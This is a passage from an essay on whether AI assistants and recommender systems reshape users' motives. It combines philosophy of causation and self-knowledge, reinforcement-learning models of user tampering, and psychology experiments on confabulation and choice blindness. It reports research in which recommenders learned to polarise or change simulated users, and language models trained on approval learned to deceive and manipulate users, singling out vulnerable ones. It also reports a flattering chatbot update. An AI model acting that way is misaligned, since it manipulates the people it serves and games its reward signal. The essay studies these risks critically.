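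An influence may also be the product of an optimiser without being one itself. A poster on a bus shelter doesn't react to anyone, but if an agency tested forty slogans and printed the one that sold most, the agency and its tests form an optimiser and the poster is its product. An assistant can be both an optimiser and the product of one. It adapts to Lena's replies within a conversation, and between versions its makers keep the changes that lengthened conversations with other people.

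### Invariance and the source of an action

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) use a related idea to defend free will against manipulation arguments. They start from an interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Both the storm and Marek can be causes of Lena's resignation by that standard, so Deery and Nahmias add a way to rank causes. Tierney and Glick set out and criticise this ranking in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*.

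The ranking depends on invariance, the extent to which a causal relationship would still hold if other things were different. As *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a post on the Brains blog, explains, invariance comes in degrees. Deery and Nahmias count one cause's relation to an effect as stronger than another's if it meets two conditions:

- With the background held fixed, the relation predicts the effect under a wider range of changes to the cause.
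- The relation goes on predicting the effect across a wider range of changes to the background.

The causal source of an action is the cause most strongly related to it in this way. Causes can tie, so two people can share responsibility for an action.

Deery and Nahmias's test case is a goddess who designs a man from conception so that he will keep a lost wallet thirty years later. A passing police officer would have been enough to change the man's decision, but the goddess has planned for that possibility, so she is the source. An ordinary man in a deterministic universe also has causes stretching back before his birth, but Deery and Nahmias argue that none of them has a comparably invariant relation to what he does. Their view gives a reason to treat Marek differently from the storm even if each changed Lena by the same amount.

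A goddess needs perfect foresight, which real persuaders lack. Deery and Nahmias later argued in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism wouldn't make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws like ours. However, feedback can replace much of that foresight. Marek couldn't have predicted what Lena would say about her sleep, but he only had to notice what she said and try something else.

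Tierney and Glick object that the two conditions, which they call reliability and stability, can favour different causes. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin. The assassin can choose poison or a gun, and Thursday or Friday, and each choice predicts a different murder. The boss can choose only whether to hire someone and whom, so the assassin's decision is the more reliable cause. But the boss's decision is more stable, since his offer gives the assassin an incentive to kill in many different circumstances. Tierney and Glick conclude that any way of resolving the conflict either gives implausible verdicts about who is responsible or ruins the reply to manipulation arguments.

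The same conflict arises for Lena. She decides through her own deliberation which advice line she applies to, when she resigns and what she tells the ward sister, while the assistant's tuning determines hardly any of this. That seems a serious problem for a theory of who is responsible, but it is less serious for the narrower question of whether an outside cause is an optimiser, because stability alone distinguishes Marek from the storm.

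Stability is always relative to a particular result, however, and here Marek and the assistant differ. Marek wants Lena to resign. The assistant's makers tuned it for conversation time, and a wish for solitude is only one of many motives that might lengthen conversations. If a worry about her health had kept Lena talking longer, the same tuning would have encouraged that worry. The tuning could therefore be very stably related to how long she talks but only loosely related to her wish for solitude. On Deery and Nahmias's test, then, Marek might be the source of her motive, while the assistant was the source only of her long conversations.

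This is a poor defence of the assistant, which could still have changed what she cares about. But it affects what effects we should expect from such an optimiser. Across a million users, it might produce a great variety of new motives associated with more use, with no motive common to them all.

### A user who can change

The formal models come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the standard set-up for a program that recommends media. It consists of states, actions (the items the program can show), a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward such as a click, and a discount factor that fixes how much later rewards count.

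A simplified version shows how motives enter. Let $u_t$ be the user's state on day $t$ and $a_t$ the item she sees. The transition rule $P(u_{t+1} \mid u_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of her state tomorrow, and $r(u_t, a_t)$ is the expected number of clicks today. The program chooses its items to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(u_t, a_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0, only today counts. If it is 1, a click in three months is worth as much as a click now.

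Because $a_t$ appears in the transition rule, what the program shows the user today affects what she will be like tomorrow. As long as later clicks count, the sum includes any clicks gained by changing her, whether or not anyone intended that.

An invented example shows the size of this benefit. A platform shows a user one item a day, either calm or outraging. While she is calm, she clicks calm items with probability 0.5 and outrage items with probability 0.4. If she becomes outraged, these probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8. Each outrage item she sees while calm has a 0.1 probability of making her permanently outraged.

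Showing her calm items for 100 days yields an expected 50 clicks. With outrage items, the probability that she is still calm at the start of day $t$ is $0.9^{t-1}$, so the expected number of clicks that day is $0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.9^{t-1}$. Over $n$ days, this adds up to $0.8n - 4(1 - 0.9^n)$, which is about 76 for 100 days.

| Day | Chance she is outraged by the end of the day | Expected clicks that day from outrage items | Total so far, outrage items | Total so far, calm items |
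|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.51 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.56 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.59 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.78 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.80 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

Outrage items earn more per day than calm ones from day four, and their total is higher from day seven. A system that looks only one day ahead never starts showing them, because each morning it compares 0.4 for an outrage item with 0.5 for a calm one and picks the calm one.

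Showing a calm user one outrage item loses 0.1 of a click today but can gain more clicks later. With probability 0.1 it turns her into someone who clicks 0.8 times a day instead of 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.03 of a click on every later day. The total expected gain exceeds the loss if at least four more days follow. Over an unlimited period with discounting, it exceeds the loss whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.77.

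The reward has no term for outrage or for changing anybody. The result would look like better service on the company's charts, since the user now clicks four items in five instead of one in two. Galbraith's point about producers applies here, because the platform created the appetite that the clicks then measure.

The numbers were chosen so that outrage would produce more clicks, and one more assumption can reverse the result. If an outraged user also deleted the app with probability 0.02 a day, daily outrage items would produce only about 37 clicks. A system that learned from clicks could then switch to calm items. This ability to switch makes it an optimiser, since a fixed schedule of outrage items would continue however few clicks it produced.

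### Incentives that nobody wrote down

A learning system doesn't need the transition rule in advance. Early in training it shows items partly at random, so some users see more outrage than others. Those users click less at first and more later. An algorithm that credits later clicks to earlier choices will raise its estimate of outrage items' value, show them more often, and collect more data of the same kind. It can do this without a concept of outrage or a theory of the user's mind.

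*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the obvious remedy, building a system that looks only one day ahead, is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a program receives that is caused by the program's own behaviour. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users is hidden if the program behaves as though it weren't there, and some changes to training can reveal it.

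Researchers tested this with deliberately tiny problems. In one, a program has to guess two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best guess for each is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The program can therefore do worse now to do better later. Programs trained in the ordinary way, by correcting each guess according to its immediate error, passed the test because they did not exploit this.

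Then Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training. Several copies of the program learn in parallel, and at intervals copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth, with small random changes to the learning settings. The measure of success stayed the same, but now the programs often failed the test. The outer loop compares copies after many steps, so it favours any copy that happened to make the sacrifice early.

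A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own past self. The designers had set the discount factor to zero, so each program should have maximised only its reward in the present round by always defecting. Some still learned to cooperate with their future selves, including some trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action.

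Companies run their own outer loop when they test versions of a product against each other. In the click example, suppose a faulty one-day-ahead system overestimates how much calm users like outrage, and so shows it to them every day. In a five-day trial, it gets about 2.4 clicks per user and a correct system gets 2.5. In a thirty-day trial, it wins by 20 to 15, and the company keeps it. Neither system plans beyond today, but the company's choice between them selects for clicks over a month, even if everybody involved thinks they are just picking the more popular version.

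Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Systems trained with the outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests and, at the same level of performance, larger changes in who used the service. The experiment shows that a change in training can increase how far a system exploits drift that is already possible. Because drift was built into the simulation, the experiment doesn't show that news feeds change people.

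A site that publishes inflammatory stories may turn moderate readers into angry ones, or it may only drive the moderates away. Average clicks rise either way, so a rise in engagement figures doesn't show whether the site changed its readers' interests or only its audience. Only a change in interests is upstream influence on anyone's motives.

They proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit later from a change it had caused. This worked in the tiny tests but failed in the news simulation. They wanted a remedy to remove a system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, because the second incentive could lead it to obstruct changes that come from good arguments.

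### Simulated users and political content

Kasirzadeh and Evans examined systems closer to the algorithms that media companies use. They first pointed out that the usual model leaves out why users click. Suppose two new users, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is much more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

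So the model needs a hidden variable for what users actually care about. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew this as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from what the recommender shows to the user's hidden interests, and another runs from those interests to her later clicks. The recommender can therefore gain reward by changing the user's interests, which they call user tampering. It can do this without access to the hidden variable, because the effects show up in her clicks.

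In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning algorithm recommended political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, after which content that matched their new views succeeded more often. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argued that existing remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that supplies its reward, would not prevent this.

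The simulation was much smaller than any real platform, though its model of users was based on a known cause of opinion change on social media. The paper also uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in the simulation, where all four amount to a probability of clicking, but in people they are very different. Somebody who clicks on more angry articles may have come to care about different things, or may just have picked up a habit she dislikes.

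In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to catch such shifts before a recommender is released. They trained a model of users on past interactions, used it to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalised recommenders that moved preferences outside a range considered safe. One option was to base that range on how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. The method depends on the user model correctly predicting how people would respond to a system they have never used, and on someone choosing the safe range.

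### From recommenders to assistants

In 2024 Carroll and another group of colleagues studied alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Most methods treat what people want as fixed. The group instead used a model in which the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, can change in response to the system. In the click example, the calm user would score 100 days of outrage badly and the outraged user would score them well, so a system that can turn one into the other can also affect its own score. They compared eight definitions of what the system ought to maximise. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be much use.

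Marcus Williams, Carroll and others then trained language models on simulated thumbs-up feedback. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive simulated users when that earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and automated judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

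Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Lena's assistant, because the system talks with its users and adapts to each one. The 2% result also suggests that checking an assistant on typical users could miss what it does to unusual ones. But the users were programs, and a system can get a thumbs-up for bad advice without changing the user's lasting concerns.

More recently, Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes treating alignment as the control of how preferences develop. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, all of which can change through interaction with an AI system. This describes users better than a single switch between calm and outraged, since a system might alter someone's evening habits for months without touching her values. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop in ways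 that people endorse on reflection, among other conditions. Their paper offers a framework and doesn't establish how quickly assistants change any of the four kinds of preference.

Other researchers are proposing systems with more of the features in the formal picture. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, recommends models that keep learning about each user from ratings, edits, engagement and the flow of conversation, so that they can serve people whom an average-based model serves badly. She acknowledges the risk of psychological manipulation and thinks limits on personalisation can manage it. She also notes the difficulty of distinguishing a stable preference from passing noise. The click example adds another difficulty, because the system may have produced the stable preference itself.

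### What is known about deployed systems

All the results above on preference-shaping systems come from mathematics or simulation. They support the conditional claim that if a system's choices can change people in ways that raise its reward, and its training counts those later rewards, it may well learn to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, had begun to use this kind of training, reinforcement learning, for recommendations. But outsiders seldom know which reward a platform uses, how many days it covers or what other rules constrain the system. The transition rule for real people has to be established by experiments on people.

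The best-documented case in a deployed assistant concerns approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. So optimising for users' reactions can shift a product in a direction its makers didn't intend. We can't tell from this episode whether any users came to want different things, and the update was withdrawn within days, which is a short time for a motive like Lena's to form.

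## How people know their own reasons

If Lena suspected that the assistant had changed what she wants, she would probably start by asking herself why she wants to leave. Immanuel Kant thought such self-examination has a limit. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that people who have made a great sacrifice cannot be certain that duty moved them. Even if they examine themselves as keenly as they can and find no other motive strong enough, the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love. We like to credit ourselves with noble motives, and we can never "get entirely behind our covert incentives".

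Kant denies only that anyone can be certain of having ruled out a further, hidden motive. He doesn't say that self-love is always the real cause, or that people never know what moves them. He also thought that people have a duty to find out whether the source of their actions is pure. As Hubacher Haerle points out, Kant believed that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, so they couldn't have this duty if knowing their own motives were impossible.

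Kant's covert incentives are also a different problem from upstream influence. In the version of Lena's story where she is really escaping a bully, she makes the kind of mistake Kant had in mind. Even if she could rule out such mistakes, she would not learn from this where her wish came from.

### Three theories of self-knowledge

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the man's list doesn't match it, the mistake is in the shopping. Anscombe called people's knowledge of their own intentional actions practical knowledge, and it is like the list because it guides the action instead of reporting it.

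On this theory, Lena knows without observation that she is writing a letter of resignation and that she is doing it to work alone. She would know this equally well whether the wish to work alone came from the assistant or from her childhood. The theory therefore predicts that people know a manipulated motive as well as any other, if it is a purpose they act for. It explains less about motives that aren't purposes. Anscombe's petition signer doesn't sign in order to admire the promoter, and his certainty that admiration influenced him looks more like a belief about a cause.

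Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) develops an idea called transparency. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not her own mind. Moran extends this to other attitudes that depend on a person's judgement. Lena can normally settle whether she wants to work alone by asking whether working alone is worth wanting, because the want is partly up to her.

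This theory's predictions about a manipulated motive depend on how the manipulation worked. If the assistant changed what seems worthwhile to Lena, she will report her new motive correctly and nothing will feel wrong. But if it gave her an urge to open the app at three in the morning, which she thinks is stupid, she will miss the urge when she asks herself what is worth wanting. She will have to discover it as a flatmate would, by noticing how often she picks up her phone. So transparency works best for the implanted motives she endorses, and she has the least reason to suspect those.

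In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers denies that people have direct access to their own desires and decisions. He argues that they are directly aware of perceptions, feelings, mental images and inner speech, and that they interpret these, together with their behaviour and circumstances, using the same ability they use to interpret other people. The interpretation is so quick that it feels like simply knowing. Lena hears herself complain about the ward, notices her relief when someone cancels a shift, and concludes that she wants to be alone.

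If Lena works out what she wants from evidence about herself, as the self-interpretation theory holds, the assistant could influence her by changing that evidence as well as by changing what she wants. If it often remarked that she sounds happiest after evenings by herself, she might conclude that she wanted solitude before she did. The theory also predicts confabulation, in which people sincerely give a reason that did not produce their action or attitude. It further predicts that a friend who has seen the same evidence should often be able to explain Lena nearly as well as she can explain herself.

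The theories of Carruthers, Moran and Anscombe give Lena no way to detect the origin of a wish by introspection, though Carruthers and Moran disagree about almost everything else.

### Why a good justification is not enough

Lena can list several good reasons for resigning without knowing which of them led her to resign. A motive must have helped to cause the action, so to know hers, Lena must correctly identify a cause of her resignation. Hubacher Haerle adds that she must be right by more than luck. Suppose Lena has read that most nurses leave because of lost sleep, assumes that she is like other nurses, and happens to be right. Her belief about her motive is true, but she doesn't know her motive because she was right only by luck.

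Some philosophers have tried to do without the causal condition. They point out that "Why did you choose this?" can be a request for a cause or for a justification, and that people who fail to report the cause often still give a decent justification. Hubacher Haerle regards this as an evasion. Anscombe's signer knows that admiration doesn't justify his signature, and he knows that it moved him to sign, so knowing what justifies an action must be different from knowing what motivated it. If being able to justify an action were enough, hardly any fluent speaker could be wrong about her motives, and nearly all the participants in the following experiments were fluent.

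### Stockings and school buses

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found an effect of position.

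In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning related pairs doubled the average frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had thought of Tide, the students said that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Nearly all of them still remembered nearly all of the pairs, so they had failed to connect the pairs with their answers.

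An earlier experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is closer to Lena's situation. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children between districts to integrate schools. One or two weeks later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing and added a fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, who had prepared arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing turned against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that the researchers would check their accuracy.

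Students who had not been in the discussions remembered their earlier opinions accurately. Among those who had, the students who had originally favoured busing remembered having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of them said the discussion had changed their minds. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

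Those students could say what they now believed, but they had lost track of what they used to believe, so they had no sign that anything had changed. Lena's feeling that she should have admitted her wish years ago would be expected if her attitude had changed without her noticing, as theirs did, but also if she really had wanted it for years. Her memory of her old attitudes is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether they changed, at least without a diary or a friend to check it against.

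### Observers who do equally well

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a response by asking themselves what would plausibly produce it, rather than by looking back at the process that did. They draw the answer from theories they share with the people around them. A person who says she enjoyed a party because of the people there may have worked out why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that none of her enemies were there.

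Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on someone who had applied to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts: whether, according to the file, the applicant was attractive, was academically excellent, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, estimated the effects from a one-line description of each fact.

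| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' estimates | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports were very accurate for the intelligence rating and useless for the other three, and in all four cases they were much the same as those of people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report isn't evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. This standard is demanding but sensible. If Lena correctly says that lost sleep made her resign, and any stranger would have guessed the same, her answer is weak evidence that she used introspection to find the reason.

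Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. An item's position may have been only one of several causes of a shopper's choice, so a shopper who named another cause may have been right. Some participants may also have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

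### Objections to the early studies

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants, could account for the new data. They also objected to treating similarity between participants' and outsiders' answers as evidence that participants lack access to their own minds. This objection has some force, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Other early critics reanalysed the job application data with what they considered more suitable statistics and found clear signs that readers had access to their mental processes.

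Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after the fact, though sometimes only seconds later. Research on thinking aloud has found that reports given after a task contain a good deal of forgetting and invention, so some of the errors may come from memory rather than introspection. That would be more reassuring for someone who is still deciding than for Lena, who is trying to reconstruct six months from memory.

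A different objection is that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the proper target of introspection is the decision process itself, which sceptics confuse with its psychological causes. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair looked better.

Hubacher Haerle reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting what he calls "the myth of the one true motive". Position and the reason the shopper gave could both have caused the choice, though sceptics assume that one rules out the other. Or, as in the chicken sandwich case, the hidden influence could have produced the motive, by making the last pair look nicer. A woman who praised the knit of that pair may have been right about her motive even though she was wrong about the stockings, which were all the same.

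This reply works against the psychologist Nick Chater, who holds that there are no true motives to find. It is less effective against the weaker scepticism that Hubacher Haerle attributes to Timothy Wilson and others, according to which people have motives but usually misreport them. The stocking data are consistent both with shoppers acting on the reasons they gave and with shoppers inventing those reasons afterwards. Hubacher Haerle concedes this and places the burden of proof on the sceptic. A shopper with no special need to defend ordinary self-knowledge might leave the matter undecided.

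### Choice blindness

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one she rejected, then ask her to explain her choice. The position of the options can't have influenced her choice through the reason she gives, because that reason is for the option she rejected. Petter Johansson and Lars Hall developed the method. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they and their colleagues presented it as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had lacked.

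Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran the first study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). As NEJM Clinician describes the design, 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. They had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed them a picture and asked why they had chosen it, but three times the picture showed the woman they had rejected. On the most generous count, participants noticed about a quarter of the switches. Their reasons for choosing faces they had actually rejected were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards showed that participants had not just been too embarrassed to speak up.

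Few people have a settled opinion about which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, moved on to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and the rest current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. A slip of paper glued to the page then came off, exposing reversed versions of two statements next to the original ratings. The experimenters asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

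Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, either immediately or in the interview afterwards, and 69% of them missed at least one of their two reversals. People who thought of themselves as having strong moral opinions did no better. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had rated the statement more strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Among politically active people, those who rated current controversies were more likely to notice a reversal at once than those who rated general principles.

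More than half of the participants (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts and estimated each speaker's position on the same scale. Their estimates correlated with participants' ratings at 0.59 for unaltered answers, and with the false position at 0.71 for reversed answers that participants accepted. So people's arguments for the reversed answers fitted those answers at least as closely as their arguments for their real answers did.

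Researchers have since applied the method to elections. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered Swedish voters' answers about issues that divided the left and right coalitions, so that the answers placed the voters in the opposite camp. The voters detected at most 22% of the changes.

Hubacher Haerle accepts that choice blindness replicates but doubts that it generalises, because participants were the targets of a magic trick that people are very unlikely to meet in ordinary life. That is a reasonable defence of everyday self-knowledge, but it doesn't help someone who is asking whether she has been manipulated, because she can't assume that her circumstances were ordinary. A similar trick could also be done without physical props. An assistant that keeps notes on its users could tell Lena that she has been saying since spring how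 much she prefers her own company. If she trusts the notes more than her memory, she may start explaining a preference that she never expressed.

Choice blindness might mean that people have no settled attitudes until someone asks for them, or that they have attitudes but defer to what seems to be their own handwriting. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found that participants in Argentina were less confident of altered answers than of unaltered ones, even when they had not detected the change. The participants apparently registered the mismatch without being able to report it. This supports the second interpretation, at least for some political opinions.

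### Knowing what matters without knowing why it does

The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality or plot. Afterwards they said how much each attribute had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much each attribute had actually mattered, then compared the two sets of weights for every participant.

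In the two studies of homes, the correlation between stated and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. In the study of films, where participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, it averaged 0.57. Many people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44.

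The studies also met Nisbett and Wilson's demanding standard. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurately estimating the weights. Participants' reports explained more of the variation in the real weights than observers' estimates did, about twice as much for homes and about five times as much for films. Introspection is a plausible explanation, though Morris and colleagues accept that participants might instead have drawn on private knowledge, such as a memory of hating a small flat.

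People were worse at identifying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The experiment also made self-knowledge easier in some ways, since participants saw the attributes in a table and were told to notice how they were choosing. In most real choices nobody lists the attributes, and such a list would leave out influences like an item's position on a shelf.

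Morris's findings about renters and Nisbett and Wilson's findings about shoppers are compatible because the two groups were reporting different things. The renters said how much they cared about a big kitchen. Nobody asked them why they cared, and even an accurate answer about how much they cared would not have shown that they could explain why. The shoppers had to identify an outside cause of a preference, and they failed. The busing students show the same difference within one group, since they could report their new opinion but not that an argument had just produced it.

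In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson drew a related distinction between the content of people's minds and the processes that produce it. They granted that people know a great deal about the content, including their sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans, but denied that this knowledge extends to the processes. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that people report the content of their present attitudes better than the causes. In some of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's reports were wrong even about content. People who were afraid of snakes became more willing to approach a boa constrictor after hearing false recordings of their own calm heartbeat, but didn't say that they were any less afraid. People also often identify obvious causes correctly, as when someone dislikes a stranger because he hit her.

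Lena's report that quiet matters more to her than company therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, particularly if her choices bear it out. Her report that the assistant had nothing to do with it deserves much less. People tend to miss causes like a friendly tone repeated nightly for six months, because no single evening stands out and few people think of a tone of voice as a reason to change jobs.

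### When an invented reason becomes true

Suppose Lena resigns on impulse one night after an unusually pleasant conversation with the assistant. When the ward sister asks why, Lena says she had to protect her sleep, though she had hardly thought about sleep before. Over the following months, she turns down a well-paid night job, goes to bed at ten and buys thick curtains. By then, protecting her sleep really is one of her motives. It explains the curtains and the job she refused, but not the resignation, because she first thought of that reason after she had resigned.

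A confabulated reason can therefore become a real one, but only for later actions. It has to affect what she does, even when acting on it means giving something up, and not just be repeated. If the ward offered her permanent day shifts and she refused without hesitation, that would suggest that sleep was still only an explanation she gave and not a reason she acted on.

David Velleman argues that people want to make sense to themselves, which gives them some reason to do what they would expect from their own account of themselves. This suggests why people's stories about their motives might become true over time. Moran's view allows for something similar, because a person who concludes that sleep is worth protecting partly settles what she wants rather than just describing it.

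The experiments give this idea some support. After arguing for altered answers, some of the Swedish voters changed how they intended to vote, although Rieznik and colleagues found no such change in Argentina. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, reversed the usual trick. Participants who reached an outcome they had wanted by a wrong movement confidently rejected it, and the mistaken rejection changed their later preferences.

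A 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues bears most directly on commitment. They altered people's answers about political issues, then asked some participants only to confirm the altered answers and others to argue for them as well. When participants rated the issues again a week later, both groups' attitudes had shifted, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued. A week is much shorter than a career, and a rating on a form is weaker evidence of a motive than turning down a job. But the comparison suggests that giving reasons for a view helped people adopt it, as having reasons is supposed to do.

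The experimenters in these studies offered no arguments. Hall and colleagues noted that participants in their moral survey used their own powers of argument on themselves. If Lena's assistant worked in a similar way, it could have asked her, with interest, what she liked about solitude, and she would have thought of reasons why it was good for her without the assistant having to persuade her.

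## Measured effects of AI systems on attitudes and actions

Researchers who ask whether an AI system has influenced someone may measure changes in the person's stated attitudes, changes in their actions, or their awareness of the system's influence. Lena, for example, might tell a survey that quiet matters more to her than it did six months ago, or she might resign, and she might or might not realise that the assistant had anything to do with either.

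An AI system's effects on stated attitudes, actions and motives can occur separately. People may change an answer on a form and do nothing about it, or give money to a charity and be no keener to give a few months later. Some people know that an AI system is influencing them and go along with it anyway. A lasting change of motive has to keep affecting what a person does after the conversation ends, and very few of the experiments so far have tested for that.

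### Finishing people's sentences

Autocomplete is one of the least noticeable ways an AI system can contribute to someone's thinking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, studied it in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions for continuing their sentences from an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

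Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an experiment with a biased AI writing assistant. When one participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants later rated their position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Those who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not, and the difference appeared even among people who had accepted none of its suggestions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had found a similar shift among people who wrote about whether social media is good for society.

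Participants who only read the suggestions as static text were influenced less than those who wrote with the assistant, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by leading them to put its views into their own writing. The choice blindness studies are consistent with this, since people who argued for an altered answer shifted further than people who only confirmed it.

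This explanation doesn't easily cover the participants who accepted no suggestions. They may have reworded the assistant's ideas, or seeing an argument while deciding what to write may have been enough to influence them. They also chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the other participants in ways that the experiment didn't control.

Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased or that the assistant had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That answer is ambiguous, because someone who had always opposed the death penalty would probably find arguments against it reasonable, and so would someone the assistant had just persuaded. In the second case, the assistant's influence may have caused the person's good opinion of it.

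Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This gives him a record of what he thought beforehand, which Lena never had.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

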